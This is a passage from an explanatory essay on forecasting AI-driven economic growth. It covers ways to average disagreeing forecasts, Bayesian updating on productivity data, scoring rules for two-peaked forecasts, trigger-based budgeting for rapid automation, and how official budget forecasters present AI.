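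The background information given to forecasters matters too. The experts in Davidson's example saw growth data for 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent US growth, but they were shown nothing about the acceleration over earlier centuries or about AI as a possible cause of another one. They also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

### Averaging forecasters who disagree

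Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and another expects 15 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. We can average their forecasts in two simple ways.

Averaging probabilities means averaging the chances that the two forecasters give each possible growth rate. The result is a mixture distribution with both forecasters' peaks. Averaging percentiles means averaging the two forecasters' growth rates at the same percentile. Their 90th percentiles are 3.3 and 18.8 percent, for example, so the average forecast has a 90th percentile of 11.1 percent. Doing this for every percentile gives a single bell curve centred on 8.5 percent.

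| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Standard deviation | 6.9 points | 2 points |
| Chance of growth below 4% | 49% | 1% |
| Chance of growth from 6.5 to 10.5% | 3% | 68% |
| Chance of growth above 12% | 42% | 4% |

Averaging percentiles has often been more accurate on ordinary economic questions, although it seems unsuitable here because it puts most of the probability on growth rates that neither forecaster expects.

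A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that an average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated, and is too cautious. For example, suppose two people start from even odds and each then sees an independent clue that raises their estimate to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who saw both clues would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94 percent, but the average of the two estimates is still 80 percent. Ranjan and Gneiting adjust the average with a curve fitted to past results, but forecasts of rapid automation have no past results to fit.

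In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler show that averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles give the same mean, but averaging percentiles always gives a narrower distribution. When they compared the methods on US growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging percentiles did better, even where the average of probabilities was already too narrow. Karger and colleagues cite this result to support using medians of the economists' percentiles as their headline figures. They pool whole distributions only to study disagreement.

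Other evidence is less favourable to averaging percentiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* tested the method on expert judgements from 49 studies. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the averaged forecasts at the 5 percent level in 28 of the studies, when accurate forecasts would have failed in only two or three. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports another result in favour of averaging percentiles when forecasters have large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice between averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities as an empirical one and proposes a method between the two.

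None of these tests involved forecasters as far apart as 2 and 15 percent. Professional forecasts of next year's growth usually differ by a point or two, mostly because people read the same data slightly differently. Averaging makes sense for those differences, but it may not for a disagreement about whether machines can do nearly all work.

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) base their advice on this distinction. They simulated epidemics and averaged the predictions of four models. When the models disagreed about whether immunity fades, the number of cases over a year was likely to be either 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 to 2,000. Averaging percentiles moved the higher peak of the combined forecast to between 1,000 and 1,500, outside both likely ranges. Averaging probabilities scored better on 84 percent of the simulated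 outcomes.

The results were different for the height of the epidemic's peak, where the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. Averaging percentiles did better 54 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

Howerton and colleagues also point out that predictions may fall into groups, with one method suitable for combining predictions within a group and another for combining the groups. For AI, this would mean averaging percentiles among economists who share a view of what AI will be able to do, then averaging probabilities across the groups. Each group's weight should come from the evidence for its view, because weighting by the number of economists in each group would mostly reflect whom the survey invited.

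Forecasters commonly drop the most extreme forecasts, which needs similar care. Doing so sharpened the averaged probabilities in the epidemic simulations, where the outlying model was deliberately made wrong, but in a survey about AI, the extreme forecasts may be the only ones that describe the second peak.

### Revising the odds as data arrive

Bayes' rule says how far a new observation should move a forecast:

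new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one scenario than under the other. Suppose the middle forecaster starts with a 7 percent chance of rapid automation, or odds of 7 to 93 (about 0.075). Suppose also that by the end of 2028, US labour productivity has grown by more than 4 percent a year for two years.

At the noise level assumed earlier, the average of eight quarters has a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If the underlying trend is still 2.1 percent, the chance of seeing more than 4 percent is 1.6 percent. Productivity can also surge for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so the forecaster raises this to 3 percent. Even on the way to rapid automation, AI's effects would still be fairly small in 2028. A trend of 3.5 percent would give about a 30 percent chance of the observation. The likelihood ratio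 is therefore 30/3 = 10, and

0.075 × 10 = 0.75,

which is a probability of 43 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often productivity surges without AI. If the forecaster puts that chance at 5 percent instead of 3, the ratio falls to 6 and the new probability to 31 percent. People who disagree about an update should first compare their estimates of that chance.

If productivity growth instead stays normal, the ratio is 70/97 = 0.72. The forecaster's 7 percent falls only to about 5 percent, because normal growth was likely in either case.

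Some indicators carry almost no information even when they are dramatic. For example, investment in data centres might have a 90 percent chance of continuing to grow if rapid automation is coming and an 85 percent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so continued growth would raise a 7 percent probability of rapid automation to only 7.4 percent.

The rule also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Faster productivity growth usually means faster GDP growth. A forecaster who gives GDP its own ratio of 10 would raise the probability from 43 to 88 percent because of nearly the same observation. The second ratio should compare how likely the GDP figures are in each scenario given the productivity figures, which would make it close to 1.

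It is better to revise a single step than the total when news concerns only that step. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters rethink long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months. Suppose passing that mark persuades the middle forecaster to raise the capability input from 60 to 90 percent. The chance of growth above 6 percent then rises only from 7.4 to 11 percent, because the probabilities for deployment and economic effect haven't changed.

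### Scoring a forecast with two peaks

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number based on the outcome, so that people can compare forecasters. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Two proper rules treat a second peak in a forecast quite differently.

The continuous ranked probability score, which Howerton and colleagues used, measures distance. If X and X′ are two random draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, the penalty is

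average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast put on the actual outcome, so it doesn't depend on how far the rest of the forecast was from that outcome. The table applies both scoring rules to the two averages of the forecasts from the forecasters who expect 2 and 15 percent growth. Lower scores are better.

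| Growth turns out to be | Distance penalty, two peaks | Distance penalty, one peak | Log penalty, two peaks | Log penalty, one peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 8.5% | 2.7 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

Under both rules, the two-peaked forecast wins if either forecaster was right and loses if growth lands in the middle. But the distance rule gives the two-peaked forecast its own best score at 8.5 percent growth, an outcome to which it assigned a very low probability, because 8.5 is not far from either peak. The logarithmic rule penalises it most there. A tournament meant to test whether outcomes have two peaks should therefore use the logarithmic rule, or at least report both.

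A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If one forecaster gives a boom a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, the second scores only 0.1 higher on the logarithmic scale when no boom comes, while the first scores 2.3 higher when one does. On average, the 10 percent forecast does better if the true chance is above about 4 percent. Over a decade of normal growth, the second forecaster will look slightly better every year, whether or not 1 percent was right. Scores on earlier steps, such as whether AI reached a given share of work hours by 2030, will separate the two forecasters sooner.

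### When a 10 percent chance is enough to act on

Preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that it is needed. Suppose a government can modernise its unemployment insurance system for $2 billion, and this would prevent $50 billion of harm during rapid automation. The break-even probability is 2/50 = 4 percent. With a 10 percent chance of rapid automation, the expected benefit is $5 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion cost. The government doesn't need to decide between 7 and 33 percent, because both are above 4 percent. The first column of the worked example gives a probability below 4 percent, so someone who accepts that estimate would decline.

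Larger commitments need a different approach. Suppose a government is setting a yearly budget to support displaced workers, who will need $10 billion under slow diffusion or $200 billion under rapid automation. Each dollar budgeted beyond the need wastes $1, and each dollar short of it does $3 of harm. With a 10 percent chance of rapid automation, the average need is 0.9 × $10 billion + 0.1 × $200 billion = $29 billion.

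The alternative is for the government to budget $10 billion, spend another $3 billion on a system that can expand quickly, and raise spending automatically when a trigger is met, such as office employment falling by 2 million in a year while other jobs grow. Suppose that waiting for the trigger does $100 billion of harm under rapid automation, and that under slow diffusion there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm costing $50 billion.

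| Plan | Loss under slow diffusion | Loss under rapid automation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for slow diffusion, $10 billion | $0 | $570 billion | $57 billion |
| Budget for the average, $29 billion | $19 billion | $513 billion | $68 billion |
| Budget for rapid automation, $200 billion | $190 billion | $0 | $171 billion |
| Trigger | $5.5 billion | $103 billion | $15 billion |

Budgeting for the average does worse than ignoring rapid automation. Each extra dollar has a 90 percent chance of being wasted and a 10 percent chance of preventing $3 of harm, so its expected loss is 90 cents and its expected gain is 30 cents. If each missing dollar did more than $9 of harm, the best fixed budget would be the full $200 billion, and in either case the average is not the best choice with costs like these.

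A trigger works only if the response comes in time. In this example, the trigger is better than the $10 billion budget as long as it prevents about a tenth of the harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing labour policy on observed effects such as displacement and wages, but warn that retraining capacity and new benefit systems take years to legislate and set up. They also note that displacement could be too sudden for the usual remedies, which would leave less time to act after the first bad figures.

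They treat dangerous capabilities differently. A model that can help design a pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security policy can't wait for economic data. Spending on technical expertise in government needs no trigger, because it is useful on any timeline.

AI Frontiers describes the dangers of expecting too much growth from AI or too little. A government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes risks a debt crisis and inflation. One that expects modest growth and gets a boom may face mass job displacement with an unemployment system built for ordinary recessions. AI Frontiers likewise recommends monitoring the indicators that distinguish the scenarios instead of averaging the extremes.

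### How official forecasters present AI

In November 2025, Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), said that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It called the impact highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. Even the full 0.8 points would leave British growth well within the range of slow diffusion. The OBR (2025) also set out a central productivity forecast and alternative scenarios in a briefing paper published with its November budget forecast.

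The familiar format of a central path with alternatives is better than a single path, but an alternative without a probability can't be used in any of the calculations above. A finance minister who learns that productivity growth might be 0.8 points higher still doesn't know whether the chance is one in three or one in thirty.

Baselines are even less informative. Among the US baselines that Karger and colleagues collected, those from the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office both put growth for 2025 to 2029 at about 2 percent. A forecaster using the sceptical inputs and one using the middle inputs could both publish a figure close to that, even though the second assigns seven times the probability to growth above 6 percent.

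A budget office could publish the missing information without changing its central forecast. It would need to state the chance of crossing each of a few thresholds by a given date, and how crossing it would affect revenue. Many countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue could grow more slowly than GDP if income shifts from wages to profits. Suppose a government collects 25 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030, but labour's share falls from about 60 to 45 percent. Revenue is then only about 23 percent higher, while millions of office workers are claiming benefits.
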